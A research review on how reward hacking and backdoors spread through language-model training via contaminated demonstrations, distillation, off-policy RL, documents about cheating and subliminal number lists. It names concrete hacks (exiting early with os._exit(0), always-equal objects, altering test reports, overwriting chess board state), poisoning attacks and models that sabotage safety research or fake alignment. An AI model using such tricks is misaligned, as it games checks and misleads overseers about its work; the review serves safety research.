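Under GRPO, a hack's advantage shrinks as more of the other answers in its group pass, so training reinforces hacks less in a larger model that solves more problems honestly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) makes the same point about hard prompts, where an exploit is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward.

Trained models also hack more when tasks are hard for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games with a built-in way to cheat. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. This is evidence about behaviour after training, but it suggests that hacking depends on a task's difficulty relative to the model's ability. Developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, which could cancel out the protection that comes with size.

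Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking many puzzles that it could have learned to solve, so the ability to solve a task honestly is not enough on its own to prevent hacking. A model's ability before RL may matter more than the ability it could eventually reach.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to vary both contamination and model size within one model family and then run RL that rewards the hack. Khalifa and colleagues varied the contamination rate only in 3B models and compared sizes only at 1.2%. Moya and colleagues varied the SFT mixture for a single small model. Hu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of model sizes, but their RL did not reward the planted behaviour.

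A decisive experiment could use five models from one family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Ideally they would have the same pretraining data, and none would be distilled from another, since distillation may explain the Gemma 2 result. Each model would train on 10,000 demonstrations containing 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 hacks (0% to 10%). The researchers would use the same hacks at every size, update all of each model's weights, and choose the learning rate for each size on clean data. All models would then go through the same number of RL steps.

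The main outcome would be whether hacks made up at least half of a model's responses by the end of RL. Let P be the probability of this, s the contamination share and N the number of parameters. The researchers could fit

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b log s + c log N.

Setting P to one half gives the share at which hacking is as likely as not to take over:

s* = e^(−a/b) · N^(−c/b).

If c is zero, models of every size need the same share of hacks in the demonstrations. If c equals b, a model ten times as large needs a tenth of the share, and if c is negative, larger models need a larger share. The formula cannot include runs with no hacks in the demonstrations, but those runs would show which models learn to hack from RL alone. Repeating some of the shares in a dataset ten times as large would show whether the result depends on the share of hacks or their number.

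Two more experiments would help explain the result. Before RL, the researchers could tell each model about the loophole and record how often it can exploit it, which would measure the model's ability to hack separately from its tendency to do so. They could also run RL on two sets of problems, one shared by all models and one chosen for each model so that it starts out solving about 30% of them. If larger models resist hacking on the shared problems but not on the matched ones, their resistance comes from solving more problems honestly.

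Each combination of model size and dose would need at least five runs with different random seeds, because a single run can be off by about a factor of two. In Hu and colleagues' work, one 4-billion-parameter model reached 20.0% with trigger B, while the average over three seeds was 10.5%. Deng and colleagues found that the median point at which hacking began in five RL runs differed by about 24% on average from the median in five more runs with the same settings.

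Testing five model sizes at six doses with five seeds each would take 150 RL runs. Deng and colleagues' runs each took about 13 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and about 49 for the 4-billion one. If GPU-hours per run keep rising with model size at that rate, the 150 runs would take roughly 8,500 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 9,000 they used for their study. The matched problems and larger datasets would add to this total.

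## Does it matter whether the bad examples come from the model itself?

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, student models learned to cheat from the answers of another model, o4-mini. In RL and on-policy distillation, models instead train on text they wrote themselves. The source matters mainly because another model can show the student a hack it would almost never have tried.

### How imitation adds a behaviour

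Suppose a student would rewrite the test in one answer out of a million. In an RL run as long as Khalifa and colleagues', it would write 160,000 answers (4,000 puzzles, eight answers to each, five passes), and the chance that none of them would rewrite the test is 85%. SFT on their contaminated data would show it a hack 935 times.

SFT also adjusts the student more strongly each time. Treat hacking as a single decision that the teacher makes with probability s and the student with probability p. SFT on the teacher's answers shifts the student's log-odds of hacking, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to

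s − p.

On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, averaged over text that the student writes. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with SFT, which corresponds to the forward KL divergence, averaged over the teacher's text. The reverse version shifts the log-odds in proportion to

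p(1 − p)[log(s/(1 − s)) − log(p/(1 − p))].

With s at 1.2% and p at one in a million, the first expression is 0.012 and the second is 0.0000094, about 1,300 times smaller. Once the student hacks in 0.6% of its answers, the two expressions are 0.0060 and 0.0042. Learning from its own text therefore slows a student mostly at the start. The same factor, p(1 − p), also appears in RL.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that an idealised form of RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model, out of all the policies that always pass. Their experiments suggest that RL changes the model less than SFT does because RL trains on the model's own text. On science questions, they compared two methods that used the model's own answers with two that used outside answers. One method in each pair also trained against wrong answers. Both methods that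 used the model's own answers changed the model less for the same gain in accuracy, and training against wrong answers made little difference.

These experiments measured how much the models forgot, not how much they hacked. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT can also reduce forgetting substantially if the model writes new training data at every epoch, but not if all the data come from the initial model.

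In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar distinction for models that work through a computer's command line. They suggest that SFT teaches individual skills, such as running a test suite, and that RL mostly changes how the model combines them. If so, a model is more likely to learn a hack that needs an unfamiliar command from SFT, while RL could teach it a hack that combines steps it already knows.

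The effect of outside data on misbehaviour seems to depend on how much the data differs from the model's own writing. Dubiński and colleagues ranked five responses to each prompt by how unlikely they were under the original model, and built five training sets from the rankings. In two model families trained with inoculation prompts, misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts rose steadily as the data became less like the model's own writing. However, in another of their comparisons, the rate in Qwen3-32B was about the same whichever model wrote the data.

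Training on a model's own hacks can also be harmful. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that one simple form of RL amounts to sampling answers from the model and running SFT on the correct ones. If hacks pass the correctness check, this procedure reinforces them too.

### Imitation or on-policy distillation before RL

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation (OPD) as preparation for the same RL. The tasks were open-ended science questions, each with a rubric that listed weighted criteria for a good answer. The students were Qwen2.5 models, and only the teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, was given the rubric.

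For SFT, the teacher wrote four answers to each question and the student imitated them. For OPD, the student wrote the answers, and at each token it learned to match the probabilities of the teacher's 256 most likely next tokens. Both versions of the student then went through RL, where Qwen3-32B scored answers against the rubric.

After 600 steps of RL, a search for key words and phrases flagged 75.2% of responses from the SFT version and 1.7% from the OPD version for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own quality. One SFT response to a physics question claimed to contain a full derivation and to be at least 7,000 words long. It contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. An OPD response to the same question included the formulas and scored 0.648.

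A response can mention the rubric and still answer the question, so Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses. They told it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The SFT version's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the OPD version's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. The flagged SFT responses therefore lost about 0.57 points each on average, so many of them must have received much of their original score without the required content.

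The hack had also weakened the training signal. The SFT version's answers were scored in groups of eight, and in 41.2% of the groups the judge gave every answer full credit, so the rubric score could no longer separate good answers from empty ones in those groups.

The two versions differed in more than who wrote the text:

- SFT gave the student one complete answer to copy, while OPD gave it probabilities for many possible next tokens.
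- SFT used batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.00001, while OPD used batches of 512 and a learning rate three times as high (these are the settings for the 3B student).
- The teacher wrote the SFT answers under an instruction to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric.

Wang and colleagues tested the last of these in a separate run, in which they asked the teacher for a complete answer and did not tell it to maximise the score. The SFT version still learned to hack, so hacking did not depend on that instruction, though the instruction may have affected the type of hack. This time the model wrote outlines instead of answers, with directions such as "provide a quantitative example". After 896 steps of RL, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its responses as outlines, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate advice, but it flagged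 few OPD responses, and regrading hardly changed their scores.

The gap was much smaller on held-out science questions, where GPT-4o-mini graded every response and gave no credit for empty claims. With the 3B student, the SFT version scored 0.682 and the OPD version 0.735. With the 7B student, the scores were 0.815 and 0.829. The different judge may account for part of the smaller gap.

Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance, which the model learned to copy during SFT and RL then reinforced. This would match what happened in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, where RL spread a trick from the SFT data. But Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the teacher's answers contained such claims, so their experiment can't show how much contaminated data it takes to induce hacking. Their analysis of hacking also doesn't include a model trained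 with RL alone, so it can't show whether SFT caused the hacking or OPD prevented hacking that RL would otherwise have produced.

### A bad teacher can still pass on its habits

In experiments with backdoored teachers, on-policy distillation (OPD) transferred the bad behaviour better than imitation did. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a trigger word. They then distilled the teachers into clean students, using a set of prompts in which 2% contained the trigger. The table shows how often a Llama-3.2-3B student gave a harmful answer.

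| Method | Writer of the training text | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities, forward KL | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities, reverse KL | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% |

The last two rows use the same objective but differ in whether the student wrote the text, a comparison that *OPD Before RL* lacks. The backdoor was stronger when the student wrote it. The backdoor still transferred when Fu and colleagues removed every harmful answer the student wrote, so the student did not need to train on the complete behaviour. The trigger changed the teacher's next-token probabilities, and this difference was enough to transfer the backdoor. When the researchers removed the difference, the student behaved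 almost the same with and without the trigger.

The student's initial token probabilities still delayed the transfer. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), Luo, Qi and colleagues added as few as 10 prompts containing a trigger to 1,000 clean ones. With those 10, a 3B student distilled from a teacher of the same size gave almost no harmful answers to triggered prompts after eight passes, but gave harmful answers to 67% of them after 16. In their set-up, the teacher's preference for a token guided the student directly only if the token was among the student's 16 most likely choices, and at first few of the teacher's preferred tokens were. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) also reports a slow start in models that accept images, for the same reason.

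Smaller students needed a larger share of contaminated examples. When a 3B teacher trained a 1.5B student for a fixed number of steps, the student gave almost no harmful answers to triggered prompts if 3% of the examples were contaminated. It answered harmfully about 20% of the time when the share was 5%, and 98% of the time when it was 10%.

How often the teacher misbehaves may explain why OPD protected against hacking in one study but spread backdoors in the others. Fu and colleagues' teachers misbehaved on at least 85% of triggered prompts, so they favoured the bad answer whenever the trigger appeared. A teacher that cheats by accident in 1.2% of its answers favours an honest continuation almost everywhere. No experiment has measured how OPD transfers a hack that the teacher rarely uses.

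Good habits also transfer well this way. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that a model trained for safety from the start passed on its resistance to later damage more effectively when the student wrote the text. OPD can also create a hack of its own. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher's probabilities happened to favour overlong, repetitive answers, and the student learned to produce them.

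### Outside answers inside RL

RL can usually reinforce a hack only after the model has tried it, but some developers remove this requirement by putting another model's answers directly into RL batches. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, LUFFY. For each maths problem, LUFFY groups seven answers from the student with one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The student learns from all eight, and LUFFY calculates their advantages over the whole group.

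When a teacher model wrote the text that a student model trains on, RL methods normally correct for the difference with an importance ratio. This is the probability that the student gives a token, divided by the probability that the teacher gave it. If the student would write a token 0.1% of the time and the teacher 90% of the time, the ratio is about 0.001 and the token has almost no influence. Full correction would therefore nearly cancel a hack that the student would not have written.

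Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. With a limit of 20%, training stops raising the probability of a well-rewarded token once it reaches 1.2 times its value at the start of the batch.

LUFFY relaxes both safeguards for outside answers. It treats the teacher's probability as 1 for every token, so the ratio is the student's probability π, and it does not clip. Yan and colleagues found that the student then quickly reinforced outside tokens to which it already assigned high probability, but not the unlikely ones. They therefore replaced π with π/(π + 0.1), which changes the weight of each token's update from π to 0.1π/(π + 0.1)². The table compares these weights with SFT's, before multiplying by the advantage.

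| Student's probability of the token | Weight in SFT | Weight in LUFFY without the change | Weight in LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The change makes very unlikely tokens count almost ten times as much, but still only about a hundredth as much as in SFT. Most tokens in a rewritten test are probably easy to predict from the ones before them, so the low weights would mainly affect the few points where the student would otherwise have gone back to solving the problem.

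Outside answers can teach a model things it cannot discover by itself. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems, and with ordinary RL its reward fell to zero because it almost never found a correct answer. With LUFFY, which adds outside solutions to RL training, its reward rose steadily. Those solutions were correct, but an outside hack that passes the test would be reinforced in the same way.

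### What a small share of outside hacks would do

The following is a calculation, not an experimental finding. If k outside answers in a group of G pass and all the others fail, the GRPO formula gives each outside answer an advantage of

√((G − k)/k).

If the outside answer is the only one in a group of eight that passes, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65. If four of the other seven pass honestly, its advantage falls to √(3/5), or about 0.77.

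| Honest passes among the student's seven answers | Advantage of one outside hack | Advantage without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

The last column applies to Yan and colleagues' own runs, which left out that division. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes LUFFY with the division and the same ratio of one outside answer in eight.

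On a hard prompt, a hack from outside the model may be the only answer that earns reward. If four honest answers also pass on an easier prompt, their combined advantage is four times the hack's.

Suppose that every outside answer passes and 1.2% of them are hacks, spread evenly over the prompts. On the hard prompts, hacks get 1.2% of the total positive advantage and the teacher's honest solutions get the rest. On prompts with four honest passes from the student, hacks get about 0.24%. If the teacher cheats mainly when it is stuck, the hacks will cluster, and if they all fell on the hardest tenth of the prompts, they would make up 12% of the outside answers there.

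Yan and colleagues' main run used 64,000 outside answers, so a 1.2% share would have been 768 hacks. This is close to the 935 exposures in Khalifa and colleagues' SFT, though Yan and colleagues' training would have given unlikely tokens much less weight. A small share might still be enough, because once the student began to write the hack itself, ordinary RL could reinforce it. On easy prompts, the same share would probably have little effect unless the hack spread from hard prompts.

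### The closest measurements

No published experiment appears to vary the share of outside reward hacks during RL. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) comes closest, studying RL where several computers share the answers they generate and an attacker controls some of the computers. The attacker's answers were correct and earned full reward, but also contained something unwanted, such as the phrase "Hail to the Thief".

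When 25% of the answers came from the attacker, the honest models included the phrase in almost 100% of their own answers within 40 steps. Each step used 12 answers to each of 32 prompts, so this took about 3,800 poisoned answers. Training treated the attacker's answers as the honest models' own, so unlikely tokens kept their full weight, which may be why the phrase spread so quickly.

Blagoev and colleagues then varied the attacker's share of the answers. When the attacker's answers were mixed with honest ones in the same groups, the attack failed at very low shares. When the attacker supplied whole groups, in a test where the unwanted behaviour was writing that 2 + 2 = 5, lower shares worked almost as well as higher ones. An attacker who controls a whole group can fill the rest of it with worthless answers, which raises the advantage of the poisoned ones. The hard prompts in the calculation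 above have the same effect, except that the failed answers come from the student.

They also calculated how the total push towards the poisoned answers depends on their number. If all the other answers fail, the total push from k poisoned answers in a group of G is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, which peaks when half the group is poisoned. One poisoned answer in eight provides two-thirds of the maximum. The push weakens as honest answers earn more reward, and most of the attacks took longer to succeed on a 3B model than on a 1.5B one.

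None of these behaviours is a reward hack, because the attacker's answers also solved the problem. A hack can earn reward where honest answers fail, so the threshold for hacks could be lower on hard prompts and higher on easy ones. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of real hacks, but only in the SFT before RL.

A direct test could use LUFFY's groups of eight and replace between 0.1% and 10% of the outside answers with hacks, separately for hard and easy prompts. A matching run could use hacks that the student wrote when told to cheat. If both runs used the same cheating method in the same proportions, any difference in results would come from how closely the hacks resemble the student's own writing.

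## Can texts that only describe cheating have the same effect?

The demonstrations discussed so far can teach a model a hack that it would otherwise almost never try. A news article or research paper can explain the same hack without showing a model using it. Pretraining text already includes such material. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point to technical papers that describe reward hacking as pervasive.

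A demonstration trains a model to write cheating code in reply to a coding problem, whereas an article about cheating only trains it to write the article. The article can change the model's behaviour only if what the model learned from it affects replies to prompts that don't mention it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. According to *Tell, don't show* (2023), a model might recall the facts while it answers or work out their consequences during training. In an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a model was trained on text about Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When a prompt cast the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

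Describing a short hack is nearly the same as showing it. For example, a document explaining that the command os._exit(0) ends a test program with a success status contains the whole hack.

### Documents about a model that cheats

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had a Claude model write two sets of documents about fictional worlds. In the pro-hacking set, Claude always hacks when it can, Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit, and hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the anti-hacking set, Claude never hacks, the environments are secure, and doing what the user wants earns the most reward. Neither set contained an example of a hack.

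The pro-hacking set had 149.9 million tokens and the anti-hacking set had 92.3 million. The researchers trained base models on one set or the other for three passes, then gave them tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone. Another model judged whether each response was a hack, such as an exaggerated review. The table gives the share of responses judged to be hacks in the two most capable models.

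| Model | No documents | Pro-hacking documents | Anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Smaller models mostly changed in the same directions, with two exceptions. The criteria for hacking were loose enough that an innocent response could count, so the models' reasoning is clearer evidence. With the pro-hacking documents, the share of responses in which the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%.

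Flagrant cheating stayed very rare. In a Python test, the prompt showed the grading code, with comments noting that a solution could overwrite the test. The Haiku model trained on pro-hacking documents tried this in 0.09% of responses and succeeded in 0.03%. The model without document training tried it in 0.02%.

Ordinary later training removed most of these effects. After either SFT or RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or nearly zero, and only slight increases in the milder kinds of hacking remained. That RL did not reward hacks, however. In a separate toy experiment where the grader accepted hacks as well as honest answers, all the models came to hack more. Those trained on pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others, even though earlier SFT had made such reasoning rare in all the models.

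### Reinforcement learning after the documents

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, continued training a pretrained model on ordinary text mixed with documents about hacking. They then gave it a short round of SFT on coding transcripts, followed by RL on coding problems from environments used in developing Claude. These environments had three known loopholes, and the RL rewarded solutions that used them: a solution could end the program before a test failed, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that changes the test report.

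*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that documents about hacking made up only 1% of the training mixture. The model still learned to hack during RL, and when it did, its scores rose sharply on every test of misalignment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Training on demonstrations can also lead to this effect, called emergent misalignment.

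MacDiarmid and colleagues chose the 1% share after trying several shares and several sets of documents. Jose and Stastny report that the team settled on a combination that caused little misalignment before RL and a lot after it. The team was not looking for the smallest share that would have an effect. The documents in the chosen combination linked hacking with misalignment, which may have helped the misbehaviour spread once the model began to hack.

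In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained the models on about 70,000 documents (roughly 150 million tokens over two passes) with no ordinary text mixed in. They then did SFT on general instructions and ran RL twice for each model on programming-contest problems with the same three loopholes. The prompts did not mention the hacks.

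Both Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) learned to hack in both runs, but the two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) did not. OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models, while the Olmo models had only been through pretraining and further training on text. That post-training may have made GPT-OSS less likely to try what the documents described, but the two families differ in many other ways.

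The wider misbehaviour was weaker and less consistent than in Anthropic's results. The average misalignment score was 5.7% to 6.3% for the larger Olmo model and 10.0% to 12.8% for the smaller one. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The smaller model did so in 65% of cases after one run and 39% after the other. Its scores also drifted upwards in a comparison run where the loopholes were closed, so hacking was not the only cause of the increase.

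The two studies also found different effects from the documents before RL. Anthropic's model was no more misaligned after training on them, but Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B were. The replication used undiluted documents, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because misalignment before RL was slightly higher when Jose and Stastny diluted their documents to 1% of the mixture.

### Knowing about a loophole and being willing to use it

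Training on documents can teach a model that a loophole exists, and it can also make the model more likely to use one it knows about. Golechha and colleagues measured these effects separately before RL. In answers to general questions about reward hacking, models trained on the documents mentioned one of the three specific hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On coding problems with no hints, the trained models hacked very rarely and the original models never did.

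RL can reinforce hacking even if a model hacks very rarely, so for the Olmo models, it was apparently enough to know about the hacks, even with little willingness to use them. The GPT-OSS models needed more. When the researchers mistakenly left a description of the hacks in the RL prompt, all four models learned to hack. The GPT-OSS models were therefore able to hack, but the documents alone had not led them to do so often enough for RL to reinforce the behavior.

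Hu and colleagues' Python test at Anthropic comes closer to isolating willingness to hack, because every model's prompt disclosed the flaw. The pro-hacking documents raised the rate of attempts from 0.02% to 0.09%. The absolute increase is tiny, but an RL run with 150,000 responses would include about 135 attempts at the higher rate before any reinforcement, compared with about 30 at the lower one.

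Jose and Stastny also told every model about the hacks. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents. They then ran RL on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that correct solutions failed. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than runs without them. In runs where the model learned to hack, the hacking rate reached about 100% with or without the documents.

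Jose and Stastny attribute the faster start to both knowledge of the hacks and the approving tone. The prompt already explained the hacks to both groups, so the tone probably mattered more. Neutral documents about the same hacks would have tested this, but Jose and Stastny did not include any.

The approving documents also did not stop the misbehaviour from spreading. The model described hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, yet after RL its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A similar message did prevent the spread when used as an inoculation prompt during RL. A model's answers about hacking are therefore a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

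### Documents that condemn hacking

If documents can spread knowledge of a hack, a warning against the hack might spread it too. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report a relevant experiment they ran at Meta. They generated 46,695 training documents from seven facts, most of which explicitly describe reward hacking as misaligned. Three of the facts also include the tricks from Anthropic's experiment by name.

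The researchers trained four base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on these documents for two passes, then on 50,000 ordinary conversations, after removing any that mentioned the hacks. The models then went through 500 steps of RL on hard programming-contest problems, with a prompt that did not mention hacking either. All four learned to hack, though Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so later and less often than the others.

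One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B, which had hardly hacked after training on Khalifa and colleagues' contaminated demonstrations. This does not show that documents induce hacking more effectively than demonstrations, because the contest problems were so hard that the models rarely solved them honestly, which left hacking as the main way to earn reward.

The documents seem to have been necessary, at least for the two models the researchers checked. To see whether hacks would spread by imitation, they gave fourteen other models code from versions of these two that had gone through RL without the documents. The other models copied essentially no hacks, which suggests that the code contained few.

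Prompts that forbade hacking also failed to prevent it. In a separate set of runs, the RL prompt described the three tricks and then either told the model not to use them or added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would. Hacking started later and was modestly less common, but it still became dominant in all four models. After RL with the harsher warning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could still identify the tricks as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions, but it no longer applied that knowledge to its own conduct. When asked about using a trick itself, it often described the trick as a way to prevent reward hacking.

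Similarly, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a model trained on documents setting out a charter sometimes quoted it word for word in its reasoning after RL, but then made the competing choice.

Models may also come to treat a claim as true after fine-tuning on documents that present it as false. Mayne and colleagues (2026) observed this effect and call it negation neglect.

A small, informal experiment applied this to hacking, using Golechha and colleagues' documents with warnings added at the start and end that the contents were false. Qwen3-30B-A3B learned about the hacks from these as well as from the originals. During RL it hacked at similar rates with either version, while the model without documents did not hack. But there were only two runs per version, and the rates varied widely between them. The models also copied the expected test outputs into their code rather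 than using the hacks in the documents. The documents may therefore have encouraged cheating in general. Or they may only have helped the model settle into the required format sooner, since the model without documents spent most of its RL learning to keep its reasoning short.

Anti-hacking text can still reduce hacking. Anthropic's anti-hacking documents, which portrayed a model that never cheats and did not explain any tricks, reduced it somewhat. Tice and colleagues found a much larger effect, though they tested models on multiple-choice dilemmas with two possible actions rather than on opportunities to earn reward by cheating. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When about 1% of the training tokens came from stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The same share of text about misbehaving systems raised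 the rate only to 51%, and had no effect on topics that the text did not cover.

A warning that explains how a hack works is therefore riskier than a text about an AI system that declines to cheat. Meta's researchers did not train a model on the same facts without the condemnation, so how much it helps is unknown.

### How much text it takes

The amounts of text in these experiments are large, and most of the researchers did not look for a minimum.

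| Study | Documents about hacking | Other doses tested | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (Anthropic) | 149.9 million tokens, undiluted, three passes | Checkpoints during training | 4.7% → 9.1% in the largest model, without RL |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | 1% of the mixture | Several shares | Learned during RL |
| Golechha and colleagues | About 70,000, undiluted, two passes | None in the main results | Learned during RL by both Olmo models, neither GPT-OSS model |
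| Jose and Stastny | About 56,000, 50% of the mixture, one pass | 10% and 1%, without RL | Learned in 10 to 15 steps of RL |
| Hu and colleagues (Meta) | 46,695, undiluted, two passes | None | Learned during RL by all four models |

The Anthropic checkpoints suggest that less text would have been enough. Hacking had begun to change by the first checkpoint, after about 14 million tokens, and most of the change had occurred by 59 million, when the model had seen fewer than half of the pro-hacking documents. But the run was planned to be much longer, and one planned to end at 59 million tokens might have gone differently.

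Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of dose on knowledge alone in *Believe It or Not*. They taught Llama-3.3-70B false facts, such as a wrong temperature for baking cakes, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and implausible facts needed more. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger one. Citing credible people and institutions made little difference, but more varied documents helped the model apply a fact in new situations.

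Jose and Stastny's diluted mixtures contained far fewer documents about hacking, roughly 11,300 when these made up 10% of the mixture and 1,500 when they made up 1%. Misalignment before RL was at least as high as with 56,000 documents, but nearly all of the increase came from a single test. Jose and Stastny did not run RL on these models, so the results do not show whether 1,500 documents would also have sped up hacking.

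Khalifa and colleagues needed about 187 demonstrations, around 250 times fewer than the documents in Meta's experiment. That ratio is weak evidence of relative potency, because nobody has compared the two by training the same model on increasing numbers of each, about the same hack, and then running the same RL. It probably takes fewer demonstrations than documents to induce hacking, since demonstrations train the cheating response directly. Documents could still matter more in practice if they are much more common in training data, and a filter that looks only for cheating solutions would miss them.

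## Can cheating pass through data that shows no sign of it?

All the contaminated data discussed so far either showed the unwanted behaviour or described it, except for the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' study of subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that shows no visible trace of it. If reward hacking spreads this way, a developer could delete every cheating answer from a teacher's output, and a student trained on the rest could still pick up some of the teacher's tendency to cheat.

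Cloud and colleagues first showed the effect in 2025. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes their best-known example, in which a system prompt gave a teacher model a preference for owls. The teacher then wrote number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) gives a version of the task in which the prompt lists the numbers 998, 799 and 388 and asks for 30 random three-digit numbers, and the teacher answers with 345, 210, 789 and so on. The student picked up the owl preference when it came from the same base model as the teacher, but a Qwen model did not pick it up from GPT-4.1.

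### Why the starting weights matter

Because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, changing them to make it prefer owls also slightly shifts the probabilities it gives to numbers. A student model that starts from the same weights can reproduce those shifts by changing its weights in a similar way, which also makes it prefer owls.

A short derivation makes this more precise. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let L be a loss that is lower the more a model prefers owls. Suppose one small training step on L produced the teacher, so that its weights are θ₀ + Δ, with Δ = −ε∇L. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on number lists. For a small Δ, its first step points along FΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly those probabilities respond to each change in the weights. The student's own owl loss then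 changes in proportion to

∇L · FΔ = −(1/ε) Δ · FΔ ≤ 0,

because Δ · FΔ is never negative. A small step on number lists therefore cannot make the student like owls less, and makes it like them more unless Δ has no effect at all on the lists. If the student starts from other weights, the derivation fails, because Δ would do something different in a different network.

Experiments have also traced the trait to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers can add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing such a vector from a prompted teacher's activations while it wrote the data stopped nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a teacher with no special prompt produced transfer.

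### A chess cheat passed on through numbers

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a tendency to hack can pass through number lists in the same way. They used ctfish, a test in which a model plays chess against an engine and can win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board state.

The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector that made it cheat. To find the vector, the researchers tried 16 random changes to it at each of 11 steps, had the model play eight games with each change, and moved the vector towards the changes that scored best. A game earned one point for a win and up to one more for how far the hacking went, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged. The finished teacher tried to hack in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

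With the vector in place, the teacher continued lists of three to eight numbers. The researchers kept the first 100,000 answers that followed the requested format of only numbers and separators. They trained the student, an unmodified copy of Qwen3.6-27B, on these answers for ten passes. At each position, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, after the researchers had removed any token that cannot appear in a number list. The student therefore learned both which number the teacher wrote and how likely the teacher was to write other numbers.

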